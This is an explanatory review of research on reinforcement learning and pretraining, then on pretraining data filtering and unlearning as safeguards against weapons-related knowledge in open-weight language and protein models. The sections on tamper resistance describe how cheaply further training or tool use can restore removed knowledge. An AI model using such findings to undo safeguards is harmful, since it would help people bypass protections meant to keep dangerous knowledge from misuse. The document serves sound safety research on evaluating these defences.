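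Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit numbers. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Three small language models had to carry out sequences of two to four operations. The results for one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, were:

| Training before RL | Single operations | Sequences, before RL | Sequences, after RL |
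|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus 100 example sequences | 100% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| The same, plus 300 example sequences | 100% | 75.1% | 98.8% |

In the first row, the model could do each operation perfectly but never completed a sequence, so RL had no successes to reinforce. In the second row, a hundred examples were enough to produce a few successes, which RL then made more frequent. The share of sequences the model could solve within 64 attempts also rose, from 18.0% to 48.2%, so by Yue and colleagues' own measure, RL had expanded what the model could do.

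One apparent exception was a model from Google's Gemma family. It had also learned only the separate operations and solved none of the test sequences before RL, yet it reached 47.6% afterwards. Qu checked the logs and found that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes seem to have been enough for RL to work. A model's failure on a test therefore doesn't prove that RL will fail, because the model may still solve some of the training problems.

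This experiment is artificial, and Qu acknowledges that real problems don't divide so neatly into steps. But it shows how human text can supply the steps and an occasional complete solution, and how practice can turn these into a reliable skill that the text alone did not produce.

### How pretraining affects the gains from RL

Theory points the same way. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), as summarised by Qu, defines a model's coverage by the probability it gives to good answers. The paper shows that coverage affects how well later methods can find those answers, and that the average prediction penalty alone doesn't capture this. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that *The Coverage Principle* also proves that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage. Pretraining would then prepare a model for RL even though its objective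 doesn't include solving problems.

Shen and colleagues measured the connection using chess. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, fine-tuned them on generated examples of reasoning about moves, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of a solution. Chess allowed the researchers to control exactly what each model had seen, which is almost impossible with a corpus of web text. After 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted this formula to the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt:

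score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pretraining loss (the average penalty for predicting human moves badly), N is the number of weights, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the compute used for RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score when C = C₀, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Models with a lower loss on human games after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL, and the rank correlation between loss and score reached 0.99 at the largest amount of RL compute. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, using 14 versions of a model with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Cursor's small experiment with continued pretraining on code is consistent with these results.

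The chess formula also implies a best way to divide compute between pretraining and RL. RL's ideal share grows with total compute, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. These percentages maximise success on the first attempt. For success within 16 attempts, further pretraining often helped more than further RL.

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so the dependence on human data in Shen and colleagues' models seems to come from how they were trained. The models had no separate search program and received no reward if they made a single wrong move. Developers train language models in a similar way.

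On easy puzzles in the study, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The researchers describe these correct moves as nearly absent before RL, which is a slight overstatement, because a random choice among the roughly 30 legal moves in a typical chess position would give each a probability of about 3%.

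*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested how little pretraining is enough by applying RL to unfinished versions of a 1-billion-weight model. It reports that after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the share of school mathematics problems solved on the first attempt from about 2% to 18%. After 10 billion tokens, RL alone did about as well as fine-tuning on worked solutions and then applying RL.

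So RL can start early, but the conditions were favourable because a fifth of the pretraining text was high-quality mathematics. On harder competition problems, RL alone raised scores by 5 to 10 points but never matched fine-tuning. The earliest versions were also unreliable. Training barely helped with some random seeds, so the researchers ran four seeds and reported the best result. Rewards during training looked nearly identical in good and bad runs, which suggests that some models had learned superficial tricks that didn't work on new problems.

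The same study offers a possible explanation for the conflicting pass@k results. When RL followed fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same questions, it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. When RL started directly from the unfinished base model, both rose. The fine-tuned model had already learned a range of solutions, so perhaps RL could only choose among them. This can't fully explain the conflict, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to RL. But those models had far more pretraining, which may have included many worked solutions.

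### How much can a reward teach?

Karpathy's complaint that RL learns "through a straw" can be made precise. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, it is about 0.08 bits, and at one in 10,000 it is 0.0015. Ten million attempts can therefore deliver at most ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training run could deliver at most about 0.66 megabytes by this route, while its pretraining corpus contained roughly 60 terabytes of text, assuming four characters per token.

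Pass-or-fail feedback seriously limits a model's ability to learn facts. Suppose a model needs an eight-digit code that never appeared in its corpus. It has to guess, and it will need tens of millions of attempts before it is likely to succeed once, whereas a single line of text would have given it the answer. It would also have to guess a person's date of birth or the measured melting point of a new compound, because it can't work these out from what it already knows.

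However, the limit applies only to information from the reward. An agent that opens a file or runs an experiment also receives observations, which can contain any amount of information. Training may then reinforce actions that depend on what the agent observed. The 1.25 megabytes is therefore an upper limit only for systems such as R1-Zero, which answered questions without tools.

The limit also restricts skill much less than it restricts knowledge of facts. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from games that each ended in a win, a draw or a loss, and so provided at most 1.58 bits of information. Even 100 million such games would provide less than 20 megabytes. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, but nobody has enough computing power to calculate it. AlphaZero needed no more facts about the world, because it could use the rules, its practice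 games and its search to learn to choose good moves.

A few bits of reward can accompany a very large gain in skill if the model already has what it needs to work out the answer. This is the case in mathematics and much of programming, where answers follow from the axioms or the code. Many useful abilities combine this kind of skill with knowledge that can't be deduced. To repair a program, for instance, a model has to know what an unfamiliar library does, which depends on choices its authors made, and also has to trace the fault, which is mostly skill. RL with simple rewards should help much more with tracing the fault than with learning what the library does.

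### What new mathematics can tell us

In 2026, AI companies have credited language models with original mathematical results. A correct proof of a new result can't have been copied from the training data, so it is good evidence that a model can go beyond human text. It also avoids a common problem with benchmarks, where the model might have already seen the questions.

Solving a problem shows what a model can do, but it is much weaker evidence that the ability came from RL. The model might have combined known techniques that it learned in pretraining, or made a huge number of attempts while a proof checker discarded the failures. To find out, someone would need to give the base model the same problem and the same number of attempts, but the companies have not disclosed enough about how they trained their models for outsiders to do this.

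AlphaProof is less recent but more informative, because Hubert and colleagues described its training in detail. Its score on past Olympiad problems rose sharply when it trained on variants of each one. This training used vastly more computing power, so the scores with and without it aren't directly comparable. But it also changed the network's weights, using proofs that AlphaProof had found itself, rather than just giving AlphaProof more attempts at the same problem.

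## What does removing material from the training corpus achieve?

Removing documents on a subject before pretraining can leave a language model with little knowledge of that subject, with little measured harm to its other abilities. Adding the missing knowledge later is usually harder than restoring knowledge a developer tried to erase after training. But anyone with the model's weights and suitable text can still train it on the subject, and researchers estimate that this often costs less than $100 in computing.

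### What filtering and unlearning assume

Pretraining data filtering removes documents or tokens on a chosen subject from the corpus before the model trains on it. Unlearning alters a model that has already learned the subject so that it no longer shows that knowledge. One simple method is to reverse the pretraining objective on the unwanted text, changing the weights to make the correct next token less likely.

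Both methods matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen what users ask and what the model answers, but someone with their own copy can remove those checks and train the model further. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance, the amount of further training needed to give a model an ability that a safeguard was meant to withhold.

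Filtering and unlearning also both assume that a model acquires the knowledge in question mainly from the corpus. This is reasonable for facts that a model can't work out for itself, since pass-or-fail rewards convey so little information. It is less reasonable for skills, which a model can build by practising steps it already knows.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) distinguish instead between knowledge and tendencies. They suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small part of its corpus, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Two other teams had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. A model may need to train on some toxic text to recognise and avoid it.

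### Filtering biology from a 6.9-billion-weight model

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of filtering in a language model. Its authors, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted a model that knew little about subjects relevant to biological weapons. They built the filter in two stages:

1. A keyword list. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents that accompany WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons. If a document in the corpus contained fewer than two of these terms, it stayed. About 92% of documents passed at this stage.
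2. A classifier. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the flagged documents and estimated whether each one really concerned the unwanted subject.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list had flagged. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part, which contained more instructional and specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final part and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. Nearly half of the flagged documents in that part therefore passed the classifier, which suggests that the strict filter discarded a lot of harmless text.

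The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They repeated some of the text for the filtered models to replace what had been removed, which kept the number of tokens the same for every model.

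To measure the result, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they made two stricter versions. One keeps 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer choices alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare them.

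The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the first, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. The researchers saw no loss of ability on 53 subjects outside biology or on tests of reading and common sense. They acknowledge that removing so much text could still have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

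### How well the filter resisted further training

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the keywords. They made two passes through the documents, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the models resisted this throughout, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

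The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the models saw in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the 10,000 steps as an upper limit on the training needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip, or $50, and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

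O'Brien and colleagues largely accept this point about compute. They write that someone who can run a hundred steps of training can almost certainly run thousands. They think the text could be the real obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Collecting good material on a truly dangerous subject might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the material has to be.

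The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by having a language model rewrite the 24,453 WMDP documents to include false information, then mixing the results into the final part of pretraining. This didn't make the models clearly more resistant, and it often raised their WMDP-Bio scores. The false documents may have taught the models the subject's vocabulary, which would help them guess.

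The study's main limitation as evidence about agents is that its models had no instruction tuning (training to follow requests) or reinforcement learning. They only answered single questions, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the models scored above 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test. The study therefore doesn't show what a filtered model would learn over millions of rollouts, but it does show that filtered models can use information supplied in the prompt.

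### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and then trained models from scratch. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the share of the above-chance score that remained was

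(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering lowered the score by only 2.9 points, though that was well outside the margin of error of 0.4 points on each score. If the model picked at random whenever it couldn't answer a question, these scores mean that it could answer about 12% of the questions without filtering and 8% with it. Filtering therefore removed a third of this ability, which was small to begin with.

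Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose at the threshold they chose. Results for mathematics varied with the threshold. A developer can remove more text by lowering the threshold, but performance in the closest harmless subjects, chemistry and biology, declines first.

The researchers' attempts to choose a classifier show how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. They compared six methods on artificial documents written by a language model. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions about what to flag worked best, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, did nearly as well. When the researchers filtered training data with the two combined, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened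 because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

Chen and colleagues showed that the model had less knowledge, but they left tamper resistance to later work, so their result doesn't show how long the reduction would last.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Suppose a news report about a flood contains one sentence on how to treat cholera. A document filter has to keep the whole report or lose it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove only the relevant tokens. In the simpler of their two methods, the model still reads the whole report, but the unwanted tokens no longer count towards the pretraining penalty:

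L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here mₜ is 0 for unwanted tokens and 1 for all others. The model is never trained to predict the treatment, but it can still use the treatment as context for later tokens. The stricter method also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small show little dangerous ability, so the researchers removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. A classifier with 224 million weights labeled each token as medical or not.

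With token filtering, the stricter method, the biggest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

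The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew with model size. This is encouraging, because the models people worry about are far larger than those tested. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. When they added errors to the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some useful knowledge.

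A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject might also fail to recognise dangerous questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model probably succeeded because it only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, it would struggle to apply different rules to two subjects both missing from its corpus.

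### Why unlearning is easier to reverse

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random direction. They measured how many tokens of medical text each 1.8-billion-weight model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, the simpler token method 3 times as many, and the stricter one 13 times as many.

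The RMU model started much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it improved almost immediately with further training. We'd expect this if unlearning mostly hides knowledge that remains in the weights, because training would then only have to undo the hiding, whereas a filtered model would have to learn the subject.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They took a language model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then trained it on harmless questions and answers and checked whether it would again give those ten authors' full names.

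Training on other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces, restored few of the forgotten names. Training on questions that asked for the full names of *different* authors restored many more. None of the forgotten names appeared in the new training text, so they must still have been in the weights.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning had suppressed the template more than the name. When harmless examples made the template likely again, the name came back with it. Unlearning with many rewordings of the questions forced the method to act on the names, and after 50 unlearning steps the researchers no longer saw any recovery.

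So better unlearning is possible, at least for this kind of fact. The experiment is artificial, because the model had learned about the authors from a small set of very similar questions rather than a varied corpus. Still, it points to an important advantage of filtering, which is that harmless text can bring back knowledge hidden in a model but can't supply facts the model never learned. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but not filtering.

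The size of filtering's advantage is much less certain. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering resisted more than ten times as much further training as the methods applied after pretraining, compared with 1.5 times in Rathi and Radford's experiment. The two teams used different models and subjects. O'Brien and colleagues also measured recovery by the model's answers to questions, while Rathi and Radford measured it by how well the model predicted text.

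### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A filter normally discards the documents it removes. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of them to train the model against the unwanted subject while it is still learning everything else. The unwanted subject was also medicine, and the models had 113 million to 1.03 billion weights.

They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on documents from the most medical 5%. In simplified form, this step is

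θ ← θ + cη ∇L_F(θ)

where L_F is the usual prediction penalty on those documents, η is the current step size of pretraining, and c sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training moves the weights so as to lower the penalty, so the plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The ordinary steps in between keep building its other abilities.

Glarou and Jaggi then trained the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The number of tokens this took was:

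| Safeguard | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression made the filter about 20 times as hard to undo, with little effect on how well the model predicted general text. It reduced performance on biology more, as every method did. RMU looks better here than in Rathi and Radford's comparison because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model whose training data they had already filtered.

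Even the best result, about 2 million tokens, is small in absolute terms. It is the length of a few hundred research papers, or 0.01% of the pretraining tokens, and every safeguard failed within the budget the researchers allowed. But predicting medical papers well is probably easier than knowing medicine, since some of the improvement must come from vocabulary and style. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model still scored lower than the document-filtered one at the end of a longer attack, although by then it did no worse than the token-filtered one.

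These figures aren't directly comparable to the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a larger model and tested specific knowledge. Together, the studies suggest that a filtered model can quickly learn to handle text on the missing subject but takes longer to learn the facts.

### Limits in biological models

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of human language. Researchers use them to design proteins or predict the effects of mutations. Their developers often release the weights, and some exclude certain viral data from the training corpus as a precaution.

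Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested this precaution on Evo 2, a DNA model with 7 billion weights. One test in their benchmark, BioRiskEval, checks how well a model's predictions about mutations match laboratory measurements. Evo 2's average correlation was 0.034, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. This rose to 0.164 after about 29 hours of further training on one H100 chip.

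Evo 2 still had some of the ability that filtering seemed to have removed, evidently learned from the sequences that remained in its corpus. When the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, without changing its weights, the predictions were about as good as those of ESM 2, a protein model trained without such a filter. Language models may likewise learn about a filtered subject from permitted subjects that overlap with it.

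The scores are low in every case. Wei, Siegel and Henderson write in a later summary, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse. It's also hard to tell how much the filter achieved, because Evo 2 and ESM 2 differ in much more than their filtering.

Maiwald and colleagues dealt with this problem by training matching protein models with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Each model used the ESM-2 design and was trained on about 315 billion tokens. On ProteinGym, another benchmark of mutation effects, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and left its results for other proteins almost unchanged.

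The effect of filtering grew with model size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's language models. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the viral score by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. The filtered models gained 36% as much from scale as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins.

Further training on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance. The most expensive case took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Maiwald and colleagues assume that training achieves 34% of this, at $4 an hour:

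24 × 10¹⁸ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 3,600) ≈ 20 hours, or about $79

This excludes the cost of finding the data, which is low for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. The cost of compute rose steeply with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

It isn't clear whether the same holds for language models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less additional training relative to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. Part of the difference may be that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. That can't be the whole explanation, because Glarou and Jaggi's larger language models also needed slightly fewer tokens in absolute terms to undo document filtering.

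### What developers say they do

Filtering training data is now common among the largest developers, but they disclose little about it. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories use basic filtering as part of their safety work, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues list statements from the same three companies and Anthropic. In these statements, no company explains precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result.

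These documents date from 2024 and 2025, so they don't establish what the companies do with their 2026 models. Anthropic has published more about its methods than most companies, but Chen and colleagues describe an experiment, not how a particular Claude model was trained.

The developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues note that Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and that ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. ESM3-open's developers also reported how much the exclusion reduced the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Because these developers said what they had left out, outside researchers could test whether the exclusions worked, which nobody outside the companies can do for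 the filters on the leading language models.

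## Can an agent learn through experience what was removed from its corpus?

An agent with a search tool can already make up for much of what a filter removed, because it can read the missing material when it needs it. It is much less clear whether reinforcement learning can put that material back into the model's weights, and nobody appears to have published a direct test. An agent could regain a filtered subject in four ways:

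- Lookup. The agent finds a document on the subject and uses it for the task at hand.
- Absorption. The agent reads such documents during RL, and training stores some of their content in its weights.
- Trial and error. The agent tries things until something works, and RL makes it more likely to do the same again.
- Inference. The model works out the missing material from related subjects that stayed in the corpus.

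### Looking it up

Lookup needs no training. The document carries the information, and the model's weights stay the same.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote each question from the abstract of a biology paper. The researchers told it to write questions that experts could answer from memory, but that other people would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the test both closed-book, with only the question in the prompt, and open-book, with the abstract included.

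The filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book test but nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows. Filtering therefore greatly reduced what the model could recall, but had very little effect on what it could do when given the relevant text.

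They compare the open-book test to a search engine that returns perfect results, with nothing noisy, misleading or contradictory. A real agent has to choose search terms, judge which sources are reliable, and often combine several of them. Ignorance of the subject should make each step harder, but the test doesn't measure how much harder.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, let models search for themselves, though they studied unlearning instead of filtering. They made two Qwen models unlearn facts about famous people or the Harry Potter books, then asked about those facts with and without tools such as web search. A higher score means that the model gave more of the answers it was supposed to have forgotten:

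| Subject and model | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people, Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |

Unlearning lowered the score on famous people by 13.1 points without tools but by only 6.0 with them. On Harry Potter, tools reduced the effect of unlearning by about half for the smaller model and about three quarters for the larger one. The unlearned models also generally used tools more often than the originals did on questions about the forgotten material.

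Chen and colleagues then used RL to discourage this. A second model judged each attempt and penalised the agent for searching for the forgotten facts or revealing them. This lowered the agent's score on famous people from 68.6 to 47.5, even though it still had its tools and kept using them for unrelated tasks. So RL can teach an agent to avoid looking something up, as well as to look it up more effectively.

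These results may overstate the problem for filtering. An unlearned model can keep traces of a subject that help it recognise the right answer, and information about celebrities and Harry Potter is easy to find online. An agent would have more trouble finding technical details that few people have published.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that repeats what it found, but much weaker for an agent that can read hundreds of documents, combine them, and do the work itself.

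### Absorbing what it reads

An agent that reads a web page during RL doesn't normally learn the page the way it would in pretraining. A rollout mixes tokens that the model wrote with tokens that a tool returned, and many training programs count only the model's own. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty on drift, the update tries to increase

J(θ) = A Σₜ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where A is the attempt's advantage, and mₜ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a token from a tool. *Search-R1* (2025), a method for training models to use a search engine, masks retrieved text in this way.

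The mask is there because the model didn't choose the words on the page. Without it, a successful attempt would make every sentence on the page more likely, including any advertisements, and a failed attempt would make even the true sentences less likely. Rathi and Radford's simpler filtering method uses the same kind of mask for a different purpose.

The agent can still learn some information from the pages it reads. If it reads a technical term on a page, uses it in a search query and then succeeds, training makes that query more likely. The agent's notes and answers also count as its own tokens, even when they repeat the page. But the agent writes them with the page still in its context, so training probably strengthens copying from a source more than memory of the page's contents.

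Other methods do train the agent on what it observes. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) has an agent act and then trains it to predict what the environment returned. In the notation above, this adds the penalty

L(θ) = −Σₜ (1 − mₜ) log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

which is the pretraining penalty applied to observations. A web page in a rollout then teaches the model much as a document in the corpus would. If a developer filtered the corpus but not the pages that the agent can open, the subject can return to the weights. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn world models, which also means learning to predict observations, so this kind of training could become more common if they are right.

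Even if an agent rarely encounters a filtered subject, it can read a lot about it over a long training run. Suppose an agent makes 5.3 million attempts, as many as in R1-Zero's training, and opens a 4,000-token page on the filtered subject in one of every 10,000. It would read about 2.1 million tokens on the subject. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, that much medical text was enough for their best-protected model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, although such a model might still lack many medical facts.

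The amount of training data a model needs also depends on what else it has learned. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on records of chess games but excluded replies to check from the training loss. A player is in check when an opposing piece attacks the king, and must respond at once. Players were in check in about 7% of positions. The researchers later restored these replies to the loss and counted how many tokens a model needed to reach a set level of skill.

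The most advanced models needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model would need to reach the same level. Counting 50 preparatory steps, which contained none of the missing replies, they needed 3.1% to 7.5%. As a control, the researchers taught some models an artificial rule that scrambled the labels of the moves. A new model learned the two rules about equally fast, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the artificial rule as for the other. So their advantage came mostly from knowing chess, not from a general ability to adapt quickly.

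The better a model had become at everything else, the fewer tokens it needed to reach the target level. Marosi and Antal took a normally trained model with the same general ability and measured how far it was above that level in logits. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so going from 73% to 88% is about one logit. Each additional logit cut the number of tokens needed about tenfold in chess and ordinary web text, and about fourfold in a notation for molecules.

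The model had supervised training on the missing examples, so the result shows how quickly a model can learn a subject from text once that text counts toward the penalty, but not whether an agent would learn as quickly from rewards.

### Discovering it by trial and error

When an agent learns by trial and error, the information comes from the environment and reinforcement learning stores it in the weights, so the agent doesn't need any document on the subject.

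Filtering the corpus makes a first success rarer, and when every attempt in a group fails, the update has nothing to reinforce. Marosi and Antal give an example from their models of molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters and uses digits to mark where a ring of atoms closes. One model that had never been trained to predict the closing digits gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004, so it would produce that digit about once in 2,500 attempts. When the researchers restored the missing training signal, two training steps raised the probability to 0.36.

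Rewards for partial progress lower the barrier. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent gets each one right 10% of the time. If only a complete solution earns a reward, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and a group of 16 attempts has a 0.16% chance of including a success. If each correct step earns something, the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts gets the first step right is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

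The agent can then learn the steps one after another, but a person or program has to recognise when a step is correct. In programming, a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, does part of this checking automatically. In many other fields, a person would need to understand the filtered subject to design the reward.

Related skills can help too, as in Qu's experiment, where RL taught a model to combine operations it already knew, but it is hard to say how closely related they have to be. Marosi and Antal took a chess model trained only on games without checks and trained it further on 3,072 replies to knight checks. On new knight checks, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90. The training replies never included blocking, because a knight's check can't be blocked, and in positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability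 fell from 0.39 to 0.35.

Of the subjects removed from a corpus, those that a computer can test are the easiest for an agent to learn through experience. If a developer removed a programming language, an agent could still write code, read the compiler's error messages and try again within seconds. A filter on computer security is therefore likely to give less protection against trial and error than a filter on biology.

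Physical experiments are much slower, and it is often unclear which step caused a failure. A laboratory completing 100 experiments a day would need about 145 years for 5.3 million attempts. A simulator would be faster but less reliable.

This comparison assumes that agents will keep needing millions of attempts. People often learn a new rule from a few, and agents are getting better at this. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts agents into unfamiliar visual games without telling them the rules. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% by September.

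That score came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that runs the model and manages its context. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context-management features. The scores don't show how much of the improvement since March came from a better general ability to explore and how much from practice on similar games.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, note that ARC-AGI-3 also depends on how well a model handles images. Their own benchmark avoids this by using 20 new text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately counterintuitive. In one, a player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. The agent plays each game five or ten times and can use what it learned from earlier attempts, but its weights never change. These are some of the normalised results:

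| Player | Peak score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Average of the best five human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Only the single best player, whom Li and colleagues picked out by peak score, reached a higher peak than any agent, though they emphasise that the best people did. Claude Opus 5.5's peak was higher than the average of the top three people (79.1), and its average score was higher than the best player's. On games like these, the strongest agents are already about as good as strong human players.

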